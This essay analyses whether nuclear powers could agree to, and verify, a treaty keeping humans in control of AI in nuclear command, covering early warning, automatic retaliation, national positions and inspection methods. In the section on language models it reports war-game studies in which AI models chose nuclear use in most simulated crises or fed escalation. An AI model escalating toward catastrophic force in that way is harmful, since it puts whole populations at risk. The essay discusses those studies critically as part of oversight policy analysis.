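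A country that expects a person in the loop and one that accepts a person on the loop could sign the same sentence and still run very different systems. Jiang wants China and the United States to exchange their definitions of human control, and the measures they use to maintain it, in talks at every level. That would help with differences in definition and practice, though he does not address Russia's legal objection.

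The unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University have made a start. The two teams wrote parallel glossaries so that each could understand what the other meant. In the American one, published by Brookings, meaningful human control has three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the action is lawful.
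- Designers have tested the weapon, and operators have the training to control it.

This definition was written for weapons in general, and it doesn't cover whether a reported attack is real, which a president needs to know in a nuclear crisis. Someone could understand the target, the weapon and the law perfectly and still retaliate against an attack that never happened.

Parallel glossaries are enough for talks, but a treaty needs a single text. That text may be easier to agree on if it drops "meaningful" and lists what the human must be able to do. A 2024 UN report on autonomous weapons, summarised by Su and colleagues, has such a list: the operator should have enough information, exercise judgement, limit the tasks and targets, change the mission, and interrupt or deactivate the system. Russia could then no longer object that the standard is only an adjective, though it could still object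 to individual items.

### A human who only approves

In the automated chain that Lin imagined, the leader has some control, because a machine cannot launch if the leader refuses the recommendation. But without another source of information, the leader cannot check a warning before believing or rejecting it.

Automation bias makes people more likely to believe a false alarm. Su and colleagues describe a gradual danger in which operators come to mistake the machine's suggestions for their own judgement. The Patriot accidents and Petrov's doubts cannot show how often a warning officer would accept a false alarm, and nobody can run the experiment that would settle it, because it would require a real leader facing what looks like a real attack.

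In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) warn of the opposite mistake, in which operators distrust an AI system entirely and so may hesitate when speed matters. They think requiring a human in the loop creates a false sense of security, and would prefer a limit on the probability of an accidental launch, such as less than one in 10 million a year.

The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power. By 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark for reactor accidents, under which a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation. The Commission explains this kind of rule with the example of a skydiver. The parachute must open above 5,000 feet, but the skydiver can choose between a ripcord and an automatic device.

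To estimate the risk of an accidental launch, Saltini and Pan would use an event tree. It starts with something going wrong, such as software that hallucinates a threat, and follows the chance that each safeguard misses the error. Suppose that false threat data appears once every ten years, that an automatic cross-check misses it one time in 1,000, and that the officer who checks the original data also misses it one time in 1,000. If every alarm that gets past both leads to a launch, the annual risk is:

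0.1 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001, or one in 10 million.

Now suppose the officer comes to trust the software and accepts one false alarm in ten. The risk rises a hundredfold, to one in 100,000 a year, although a human is still in the loop. These figures are invented, but they show how much the value of a human check depends on how often the human catches errors the machine missed.

The simple multiplication also assumes that an error in the cross-check doesn't make an error by the officer more likely. That assumption would have failed in November 1979, when the training tape could have misled every check that relied on the sensors. Such linked failures are hard to estimate. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method has trouble with human and organisational factors, and that countries may be unable to calculate the risk with confidence. A number that governments can't calculate would make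 a poor treaty obligation, but an event tree could still help each government find weak checks in its own system.

The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), by Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, recommends that governments put a "firebreak" between early-warning systems and the systems that authorise nuclear use, so that a person would have to carry the output of the first to the second. This would stop a false alarm from setting off a launch automatically, but to detect the false alarm, the person would also need an independent source, as Petrov had, and enough time to consult it.

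### Language models as players and advisers

A chatbot adviser is harder to regulate than a warning system because its advice can reach a leader through other people. If an aide asks a model for options and turns the answer into a memo, the leader receives it as the aide's advice. Three aides might consult the same model and appear to agree independently. The words "sole source" in the information clause would not cover either case. Shanahan's proposed rule that analysts disclose their use of language models would help, and a treaty could count all advice that depends on one model as a single source.

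War games give some reason for concern about such advice. Jiang cites a recent King's College London study in which advanced AI models tended to choose nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Su and colleagues cite earlier studies and war games in which language models sped up decisions or contributed to escalation. They also point to a likely weakness of any such adviser, since the world has had very few nuclear crises for a model to learn from.

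The 95% figure is alarming, but it is weak evidence about what would happen with a human in charge. The models in the study chose whether to use nuclear weapons, which the decision clause would already forbid. An adviser's influence depends on whether people follow the advice, and a game between models can't measure that. The percentage also depends on the crises the researchers wrote and the options they offered. Jiang does not say whether the models struck first or retaliated, or whether they fired one weapon or hundreds. An experiment closer to the treaty question would give human teams the same crisis with and without a model's advice, and sometimes make the advice wrong.

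### What a broad ban would give up

The head of the UN's disarmament research institute told the South China Morning Post that countries broadly agree on keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is a fair description of their views on the launch decision but not on the rest of the system. The US military plans to use AI in nuclear command. Jiang reports that Chinese strategists think AI could make nuclear command systems faster and more resilient but could also overload leaders with information. Russia's submission on military AI lists using AI to gather and process information as one way to reduce risk.

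Taken literally, a ban on all AI in nuclear command would also forbid trivial uses. Lin gives the example of a word processor that completes a typist's sentences. He considers a use less risky when the stakes are low, people have time to review the output, and operators can isolate the system if it fails. Predicting which missile parts will need replacing fits that description fairly well, but early warning does not, because the stakes are enormous and there is little time to review the output.

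Yet early warning is also where AI might do the most good. Lin suggests that it could resolve conflicting signals faster, and Su and colleagues suggest that earlier detection could give leaders more time. On Blair's timetable, faster analysis could save at most the three minutes between the satellite's detection and the warning teams' report. Saving even two minutes would be valuable to a president with about seven minutes to deliberate. But AI could not make the ground radars detect the missiles sooner, because the missiles first have to rise into view.

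A ban that kept such tools out of early warning could therefore increase the danger. Leaders would have less time and perhaps face more false alarms. A state that feared missing a stealthy attack might also keep its forces on higher alert.

The first of two good arguments on the other side is that the tools may not work in a crisis. Klare and Liang point out that developers would have to train warning software on simulated attacks, for lack of real ones. Software trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks might learn patterns that exist only in the simulations, and then mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* quotes Shanahan's warning that combining many data sources with AI "may create false confidence".

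The second is that governments might use the extra time badly. Su and colleagues note that launch on warning is practical only with very good early warning. Better software could therefore lead more states to adopt it, so that although each warning would be more reliable, more countries would be prepared to launch because of one. Jiang cites some Chinese experts who prefer to remove the time pressure through a policy of no first use, which they think would simplify nuclear command. A state willing to wait for the first explosion before launching would have much less need for the three minutes that AI might save.

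On balance, it makes more sense to allow AI in early warning and regulate how much a government may rely on it. The information clause could read: "No one may order or carry out a nuclear launch in response to a warning until a person with authority to reject the warning has confirmed it from a source that does not share its data or software." This version does not depend on a definition of AI, and "no one" includes a duty officer as well as a president. The United States, which already wants both satellite and radar data, might be able to comply by processing them separately. Pakistan would find it much harder because it has far less time to assess a missile. In a system like Perimeter, an officer who had lost contact with headquarters could not launch based on the sensor network alone, which would defeat much of the system's purpose.

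## Why nuclear powers might accept or refuse a binding limit

Leaders usually want to decide for themselves whether a war becomes nuclear, and a machine that launches without them takes that choice away. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz, who worked on new technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, expects this to restrain most governments. He adds that armed forces want weapons that work and find it hard to test AI well enough to trust it. In 2016 the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 because he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

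In a dictatorship, the wish for control can instead favor automation. An autocrat may worry that his officers would disobey a launch order, and an algorithm would reduce the number of people needed to carry it out. Horowitz therefore suspects that autocracies might accept more dangerous uses of AI in nuclear command. This prediction comes from theory, and he says nobody yet has the evidence to test such claims.

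Each nuclear power has a stake in how well the others' systems work, because a mistaken launch would also devastate the country it hits. That is a reason to want a treaty, though one would add little if every government restrained itself. *Revamping Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2020) gave the example of the early-warning system that China was developing, which could let China launch on warning but might also mistake an American missile test for an attack. The same paper observed that Washington and Beijing both worried more about deliberate aggression than about accidents, which helps explain why their shared interest in preventing accidents has produced so little.

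### The appeal of automatic retaliation

The fear of losing the leadership in a surprise attack led to pre-delegation. It is also the main reason to want automatic retaliation, which might deter such an attack. Horowitz's argument centres on this fear. He expects countries that are confident they could retaliate to avoid dangerous uses of AI, and countries that are not confident to be less willing to negotiate or sign a human-control rule.

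Automation might also help a country threaten others. In the game of chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automated nuclear launch has a similar effect. They asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO against certain kinds of military help. Each respondent read either a vague threat, an explicit nuclear threat that people would carry out, or one that an automated system would carry out.

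Respondents found explicit threats more credible than vague ones and were more willing to give in to them. All three experiments also produced some evidence that automation made a threat more credible or more effective, though the researchers call that evidence "somewhat inconsistent". But automation also had drawbacks. The public saw Russia as more dangerous, and was more inclined to support military spending, after an automated threat than after a vague one. The public also thought automated threats were more likely to end in an accidental launch, but the members of Parliament did not.

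A survey about an imaginary crisis can't show what a prime minister would do in a real one, but these results make it easier for a government considering automation to believe that rivals would take it seriously. A government could act on that belief without proof that automation works.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, country A faces a rival, B, which has a 5 in 10,000 chance each year of launching a surprise attack. The attack would destroy A and kill its leaders so quickly that A would retaliate only one time in five. A could instead delegate retaliation to an automatic system that always responds. B would then have more to fear, and the yearly chance of an attack would fall to 2 in 10,000. But the system would add a 2 in 10,000 yearly chance of a mistaken launch. That launch would destroy B, and B's surviving forces would destroy A in return.

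These yearly chances are easier to compare as the number of events to expect in 10,000 years.

| Expected events in 10,000 years | A keeps human control | A delegates |
|---|---|---|
| B attacks A | 5 | 2 |
| A launches by mistake | 0 | 2 |
| Destructions of A | 5 | 4 |
| Destructions of B | 1 | 4 |
| Total destructions | 6 | 8 |

Delegation benefits A if only A's losses count, because it prevents three attacks and adds only two mistakes. It would stop benefiting A if the system made more than three mistakes in 10,000 years. If B's losses count too, delegation does more harm than good, because the number of times either side is destroyed rises from six to eight. The total still rises, from five to six, if we exclude B's losses when A retaliates against a real attack, on the grounds that B deserves no sympathy in those cases.

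B can make the same calculation. Suppose A is as likely to attack B as B is to attack A, and B could install an identical system. The next table gives the expected destructions of each country, including those it brings on itself by attacking.

| Who delegates | Destructions of A | Destructions of B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 6 |
| Only A | 5 | 9 |
| Only B | 9 | 5 |
| Both | 8 | 8 |

Whatever B does, A is better off delegating, because its losses fall from six to five if B does not delegate and from nine to eight if B does. The same is true of B. But if both delegate, each suffers eight destructions instead of the six it would suffer if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the best argument for a binding limit. A government that pledges restraint on its own is exposed if its rival delegates, whereas a ban that both sides kept would make both safer.

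The result depends on how often the systems make mistakes. If each system made fewer than one mistake in 10,000 years, automatic retaliation would make both countries safer, and a ban would do harm. If each made more than three mistakes in that time, neither country would want such a system. A treaty changes what well-informed governments do only between those two rates, and nobody knows the real rates. Horowitz expects people to overestimate new technology early on, so a government could easily install a system it would have rejected had it known the true risk.

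The example also omits the argument that systems like Perimeter give leaders less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. If an automatic system prevented enough human mistakes of that kind, it might do more good than harm, even after counting the rival's losses.

But a country can make retaliation more certain without automating it. It can put missiles on submarines, which are hard to find at sea. A 2018 Tsinghua University report, summarised in Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), suggested making missile silos harder to destroy. Horowitz mentions that larger arsenals might also reduce the temptation to automate. This is awkward for arms control, because a treaty that cut a nervous country's missiles could make automatic retaliation more attractive to it.

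### The end of New START

Any human-control treaty would have little existing arms control to build on. The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START), signed in 2010, limited the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could deploy. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century (Associated Press, 2026).

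Russian President Vladimir Putin proposed in September 2025 that Russia and the United States informally keep to New START's limits for another year. Trump initially called this a "good idea", but his government never formally answered (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). In January Trump said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires", and on the day it did, he called it "badly negotiated", the German broadcaster DW reported. He wanted nuclear experts to work on a new treaty instead. Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

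The American terms for a replacement for New START are demanding. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, wanted it to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the short-range ones that New START left out, and to address the growth of China's arsenal. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, replied that China would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage" because the United States and Russia, which have larger arsenals, had to make cuts first.

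A rule on human control would avoid this dispute, since it requires nobody to count or cut weapons. Governments could still use it as a bargaining chip in a wider negotiation. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (September 2026), Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, criticized the Trump administration for not engaging constructively with Russia or China on nuclear matters since New START ended. He wants the major powers to make a formal and ideally binding commitment to human control.

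The leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen in November. They agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. But on 20 November Sergey Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said that the conditions for official disarmament talks, with or without China, did not yet exist, according to *Рябков* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. In December the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) announced three-way discussions. These positions are compatible because risk reduction covers much more than disarmament, and human control of nuclear weapons would fit on a risk-reduction agenda.

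### The United States

The United States would give up the least by agreeing that machines may not launch nuclear weapons. Its missile submarines make it fairly confident that it could retaliate, so an automatic system would add little. Horowitz thinks this confidence may explain why senior officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the core of nuclear command. A few American scholars have proposed a national "dead hand", but no administration has adopted one. Washington generally opposes limits on military capabilities, and Horowitz sees its willingness to consider this one as an opening for a wider agreement.

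Nuclear powers would give up more by accepting a limit on AI used for warning and advice. The Arms Control Association quotes the head of Strategic Command telling Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission of analysing large streams of data. The Pentagon would probably resist a rule that opened those tools to negotiation. According to Saalman, the administration's 2025 AI plan puts competitiveness ahead of regulation, and the administration's failure to publish a new nuclear posture review makes it harder to tell how firm the older commitments are.

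American officials may also worry that if the United States explained how it keeps its systems reliable, China could use the information to make better weapons. Horowitz therefore suggests sharing only techniques that improve safety without improving performance, though he admits that nobody knows how to do this with AI.

A harsher objection comes from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, which argues that China favours AI arms control because it "intends to cheat" and gain an advantage. Cheating would be a serious problem if a treaty made the United States give up useful early-warning software. The objection is weaker against a ban on letting machines make launch decisions, which Washington doesn't intend to do anyway. If China secretly automated its launches, Americans would be in danger with or without the treaty, and the United States would have given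 up almost nothing by signing it. The greater risk is that the treaty would make Washington less watchful.

### China

China's doctrine fits well with human control. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so in principle it can wait until an attack has happened. Authority over launches is also highly centralised. Saalman cites a study that concluded launch orders would probably go straight from the Central Military Commission, the top military leadership, to the missile units. A ban on machine launch decisions would protect this centralised control.

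But changes to China's forces could make a promise to wait less convincing. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control lists early warning and "rapid response" among the capabilities it is building. Better warning might reassure Chinese leaders that they could retaliate, and so reduce the appeal of automation. It would also expose them to false alarms, such as the misread missile test that Acton and colleagues described. China therefore has more reason to discuss warning systems with the United States, but also more information about them to protect.

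China has long resisted transparency about its nuclear forces. Saalman finds that China's official publications set out principles but give few details about how command works. Secrecy makes particular sense for China's smaller force, because an enemy that knew where its missiles and command posts were could plan to destroy them. The Arms Control Association estimates that China has about 550 strategic launchers, including empty silos, while the United States and Russia each have just under 800. The gap has narrowed, but China still uses it to argue that others must act first.

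In 2020, Acton and colleagues complained that China had never said whether arms control without reductions could improve its security. Its acceptance of the human-control sentence in 2024 suggests that it thinks such arms control can, at least when an agreement requires no disclosure. China might be willing to turn that sentence into a treaty, but it would be much less likely to agree to tell Washington which sensors inform its leaders' decisions.

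Taiwan is another obstacle. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to pursue "strategic stability", which for nuclear specialists usually means that neither side feels pressure to strike first. Liu shows in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* that the two sides meant different things by the phrase. The American account emphasised trade and practical results, while China linked the phrase to respect for its "core interests", and Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries. If Beijing uses a human-control treaty to seek concessions on Taiwan, the treaty could fail even if both governments accept all its terms on AI.

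### Russia

Russia has the strongest reasons among the three largest powers to keep automation available. It considers its conventional forces weaker than NATO's, and it fears that precise American missiles and missile defences could prevent it from retaliating. That kind of fear led to Perimeter and, in part, to newer weapons such as Poseidon. In the worked example, Russia would expect delegation to bring a larger drop in the chance of attack than the United States would expect.

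Russia could accept the narrowest ban and keep Perimeter, but the stricter rule on warning would make Perimeter much less valuable. Russia might agree to the stricter rule in exchange for concessions that made it feel less vulnerable. Acton and colleagues report that Russia wants legally binding guarantees on American missile defences, and the United States is now planning a larger missile defence system, the Golden Dome.

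Russia is also sceptical of agreements that are only politically binding, according to Acton and colleagues. This partly helps the case for a treaty, since another joint statement would not satisfy Moscow. But Putin's proposal on New START was an informal undertaking, and Lavrov renewed it after the treaty expired. Russia seems willing to use informal arrangements when they preserve limits it likes.

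### Britain, France, India and Pakistan

Britain and France could sign a human-control rule more easily than a treaty on numbers. The Arms Control Association counts about 96 strategic launchers between them, far below the other recognised nuclear powers. Both keep missile submarines at sea, which makes a disarming first strike difficult. Horowitz doubts that AI will soon change this, even though British submarines must pass through known chokepoints, because tracking them would require many sensors and better batteries as well as better software.

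Britain also relies on people rather than machines in case an attack destroys its government. Each prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if that happens. A treaty banning launches by machines would allow this practice, but one requiring the national leadership to keep absolute control, as Jiang proposed for the United States and China, might not.

France is coming to rely more on nuclear weapons. President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its arsenal and adopt "forward deterrence" to protect other European countries. France has no evident need for automatic launch, but it would probably want any treaty to leave it free to expand and redeploy its forces.

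India and Pakistan would have less time to decide in a crisis, and they have less in common. India says it will not use nuclear weapons first, so like China it should find it easy to accept a ban on letting machines decide to launch. But Saalman finds Indian AI officials reluctant to discuss nuclear applications at all, let alone commitments, and notes that references to nuclear disarmament in Indian AI documents have been disappearing from the internet. Because India also has to consider China, it might not want to accept limits that applied only to itself and Pakistan.

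Pakistan doesn't rule out using nuclear weapons first, and it has little territory in which to hide its forces from India. Horowitz names Pakistan and North Korea as countries that might find automation tempting. Pakistan could sign a broad statement to win diplomatic credit, but it would struggle to confirm every warning independently unless India also agreed to some restraint near Pakistan's command centres. A treaty may need to offer something in return to the countries that would gain most from automatic retaliation, because their signatures would generally reduce the danger most.

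### Whether AI makes agreement easier

Perry World House argues that concern about AI has created momentum for cooperation at a time when most other nuclear diplomacy has stalled, and that governments could use this momentum to reduce nuclear risks outside traditional arms control. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi is a modest example. Horowitz directs Perry World House, so his agreement should not count as independent support.

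Justin Canfil of Carnegie Mellon University is less hopeful. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil (2019) points out that governments usually regulate weapons that at least one of them already has. He attributes this to secrecy. A country with an early lead hides its work so that others cannot copy it, and its rivals hide theirs too, so the leader cannot tell how fast they are catching up. It sees no reason to give up its advantage until the competition is obvious, and by then the technology is usually in use or close to it. Only a government that suspects its lead will be short has a good reason to agree early. Canfil supports the argument with a formal model, data on agreements since 1850, and case studies of weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems.

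Canfil's argument applies better to some parts of a human-control treaty than to others. AI that helps leaders understand an attack could be a real advantage, and governments conceal their progress on it, so they will probably wait to limit it. No country seems to regard machine launch decisions as a lead to protect, so that part of a treaty could come early, as Perry World House hopes. The United States may meet Canfil's condition for acting early even on warning systems, because it can hardly count on a long lead when Perry World House already ranks China beside it as a global leader in AI.

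Another objection is that AI changes too fast for any treaty. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design rules. Negotiators might spend years limiting a kind of model that nobody uses by the time the treaty takes effect.

Perry World House replies that a limit has to keep up with how fast armed forces adopt AI, not how fast laboratories improve it. Militaries take years to adopt a new system because they have to test it, train people and change their routines. Perry World House adds that private companies' involvement can help, because some of their testing standards are already public and a treaty could refer to them without exposing classified programmes. Scharre and Depp (2026) provide some support for the reply in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. They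 found in June that the Pentagon's use of AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence and office work.

The reply is convincing for AI inside nuclear command but less convincing for the systems around it. Scharre and Depp also report that the Pentagon had used AI for intelligence and planning in recent operations in Iran, and such work can influence nuclear briefings even though it happens outside the command system. Hostile groups are faster still, because they can use a new model to break into a network without waiting for a military to test it or train anyone.

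Negotiators could allow for these different speeds by putting technical standards, such as those for testing software or keeping intruders out, in an annex that experts update every year or two without reopening the treaty. The rule that a person must make the launch decision, and must first confirm the warning from a separate source, would not need such updates because it would apply in the same way whichever model was in use.

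## Whether compliance could be checked

If nuclear powers agreed that a person must confirm every warning and make every launch decision, each would have to trust the others or find a way to check. Countries can check limits on missiles by counting them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the United States and Russia did this under three treaties, the last of them New START. Each government told the other where its missiles and bombers were. The treaties allowed 10 to 28 inspections a year, in which inspectors mostly counted and measured things, and each side used satellites to look for weapons the other had not declared.

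Lin concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that limits on AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". A launch program has no length or weight to measure, and Lin argues that inspectors on site would do little better than satellites. They cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing its code, which a determined government could disguise. If the program is a neural network, even a genuine copy might not help, because its knowledge consists of a vast set of numbers that people generally cannot interpret.

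Software is also quick to change. A country that wanted to break a limit on silos would have to dig for months in view of satellites, but it could install a forbidden program as soon as inspectors left and remove it before they returned. Governments also guard their command systems even more closely than their weapons. Washington and Moscow were willing to tell each other where their missile bases were, but an enemy who learned how launch orders reach those bases might be able to block the orders and prevent retaliation.

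*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that earlier verification relied on physical measurements that experts could check independently. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked identical from the outside, but the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI, because methods for examining the inside of a neural network do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

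All this applies to the software covered by a human-control rule. The rule would also cover keys, safes and codes, which inspectors can look at.

### What inspectors learn by accident

A government could, in principle, prove that it was complying with a treaty by letting inspectors go anywhere, but governments seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In their model, one state can secretly build up its arms while another watches for signs of it and can respond with its own build-up or an attack. For an agreement to work, the watching state must have a high enough chance of detecting a violation that cheating is not worth the risk. But its inspectors must not learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

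In the model, the obstacle to an agreement is that inspectors see more than whether a state is complying. If they saw only that, the two sides could always find an acceptable agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because sufficiently thorough inspections would make trust unnecessary.

In one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies knew that Iraq was good at hiding things, so the lack of direct evidence did little to reassure them, and the United States invaded in 2003. A country that keeps inspectors out of its command posts may likewise be complying fully.

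According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is worst for capabilities that are small, quick to produce and hard to tell from permitted ones, particularly when they are at military sites that hold other secrets. Nuclear command software closely fits this description. Coe and Vaynman contrast warships with cyber weapons. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which they could monitor through ordinary espionage, but reached no comparable limits on armies or air forces.

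Small nuclear powers, which already rely heavily on secrecy to protect their forces, would find inspections especially risky. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, expects monitoring and security to be harder to combine when forces are small.

Better technology may not solve this. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that the analytical tools that help a monitor find violations also help it extract secrets from the same data, including old data it has kept until the tools improve. The inspected country therefore restricts what it hands over, which leaves more doubt about compliance, and its rival then demands more access. Daley was writing about monitoring large AI training runs, but his argument seems to apply at least as well to nuclear command, where even a record of how long each step takes would help an enemy time an attack. He wants inspected countries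 to be able to check what a monitoring system has collected and kept, but admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

The trade-off can ease over time. Coe and Vaynman attribute the INF Treaty, which allowed inspections, partly to such a change between two rounds of negotiations. A summary of Vaynman's later book on the subject, in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, suggests that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. A verification plan that Moscow or Beijing would reject today might therefore be worth preparing.

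### How much detection is enough

A simple calculation, separate from Coe and Vaynman's model, gives an idea of how good the monitoring has to be. Suppose that a government gains *g* if it cheats undetected and loses *c* if its rival catches it. If the probability of detection is *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*g* − *pc* on average. Compliance is worth zero, so the government does better to comply when:

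*p* > *g*/(*g* + *c*)

If *g* is 1 and *c* is 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%, so monitoring that missed nearly four violations in five would still deter cheating. By comparison, Baker reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting diversion of the most sensitive material. A 90% chance would deter a government whose gain from cheating was almost nine times its loss if caught.

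The threshold rises with the gain, so the governments most tempted by automatic retaliation would need the closest watching.

| Gain from cheating | Loss if caught | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | More than 20% |
| 4 | 4 | More than 50% |
| 16 | 4 | More than 80% |

Intrusive checks also harm the inspected country's security by exposing its secrets. Suppose the treaty is worth 2 to that country, and each 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of detection exposes secrets worth 0.5. The country loses these secrets whether it cheats or complies, so the threshold stays the same. But it will not sign if the secrets are worth more than the treaty, so it will accept at most a 40% chance of detection. A treaty is then possible in the first row of the table but not in the other two. If the secrets were worth twice as much, the country would accept at most 20%, and no treaty would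 be possible in any row.

How much a violator loses by being caught also depends on how its rival responds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If half of all detected violations went unpunished and the violator kept its gain, the 20% threshold would rise to 40%. However, the institute is a committed sceptic of arms control, and Washington did respond to the one serious allegation of secret cheating in the three treaties that Baker studied in most detail. It accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty, and then left the treaty. But withdrawal punishes a violator only as much as the violator valued the other side's restraint.

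Detection also has to come early enough for a state to respond. A state whose satellite finds an extra silo has months to react, but if the first sign of an automated launch system is a launch, detection is useless. Only detection before a crisis should therefore count towards *p*.

### Five possible checks

**Declarations of doctrine** are the least intrusive option. Each government would describe which officials must approve a launch, which sources they must consult and which functions software may perform. The declarations would show what each government is prepared to be held to and how rivals differ in their understanding of human control. However, a government could lie, and Saltini and Pan see "no simple way to verify" such commitments, even if every nuclear-armed state makes one.

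Baker argues that reporting requirements are useful even when governments file false reports, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration. The discrepancy contributed to the agency's conclusion that Syria had very likely been building a secret reactor. Similarly, a leaked manual or a defector's account could one day contradict a statement that two named posts must each confirm a warning from separate sensors, whereas a statement that humans have a "decisive role" is too vague to contradict in this way.

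**An exchange of test standards** could let governments compare how they decide that software is reliable enough to use, including how they simulate false alarms, how many errors they tolerate and when a software change requires a new test. Su and colleagues favour such common frameworks and cite past cooperation on permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right codes. There may be little to exchange at first. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) reports that participants in a workshop on AI in nuclear command knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals to expand the use of AI there.

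A shared standard would make accidents less likely even if nobody could enforce it, because each government wants its own warning system to work. But it would provide only weak evidence of compliance, because a government could test one program and install another, or apply the standard to everything except the system it wanted to hide. It would also have to keep the test results secret, since a list of the false signals that fool a warning system would help an attacker.

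**Observed exercises** would let rivals watch officers handle a simulated warning. Acton and colleagues offer a partial model in their proposal that Russia observe American missile defence tests near Hawaii and measure the interceptors' speed with its own equipment. In a command exercise, observers might supply a false alarm themselves and see whether the officers questioned it. If they did, this would show that they had a procedure for rejecting a warning and knew how to use it.

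But Russia could measure a rocket's speed for itself, whereas a government can stage an exercise. Officers who knew that foreigners were watching would probably follow procedure more carefully than usual. Perimeter would be especially hard to check because someone has to switch it on, apparently in a crisis. A peacetime exercise could truthfully show humans in control at every step without showing what happens once Perimeter is on. START I, a 1991 treaty, let either country suspend almost all monitoring while it dispersed its forces in a crisis. A treaty on nuclear command would probably need a similar exception, which would stop the monitoring when a government was most tempted to automate.

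**Demonstrations of physical authorisation steps** look more promising. A crew could show inspectors that a launcher does nothing until two people turn their keys, or that an officer must carry a warning by hand from one computer to another because no cable connects them. Inspectors would not need to read any code. They could also make cheating harder with methods from missile inspections, such as giving short notice and choosing at random what to inspect.

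Suppose a government secretly bypassed the keys on one launcher in ten, and inspectors chose five launchers at random. They would have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of picking at least one altered launcher. If they missed half of the bypasses on the launchers they inspected, the chance of catching the government would still be about 23%, slightly above the 20% threshold. The figures are invented, but they show that a modest number of visits could deter a government with little to gain from cheating.

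Inspectors on the same visits would miss a violation further up the chain of command. A program in the capital could write launch orders with valid codes, and the demonstration would still succeed. To catch this, inspectors would have to see the war room and every backup centre, and few governments would agree to that.

**Inspection of hardware** is the most intrusive option. Inspectors could trace cables, look for unexpected connections, and check whether a launch centre contains the specialised chips that large AI models use. They could also seal equipment so that they would notice later changes. To protect secrets, Acton and colleagues' plan for inspecting empty warhead stores would let the host cover sensitive objects while inspectors use radiation detectors to confirm that no nuclear material is underneath. This works because warheads emit radiation. It would not work for AI, because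 a covered computer emits nothing that would show whether it is ranking launch options or doing unrelated work.

Much of the optimism about checking AI treaties comes from work on chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspections that count chips and re-run a computing job to confirm that it was what its owner claimed. Baker thinks that, with enough preparation, such checks could become about as manageable as those in past nuclear treaties. His argument does not really contradict Lin on nuclear command, although *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) presents it as a counterpoint to scepticism about AI verification. Baker considered the training of large models, which takes thousands of specialised chips, while a system like Perimeter could run on almost any computer.

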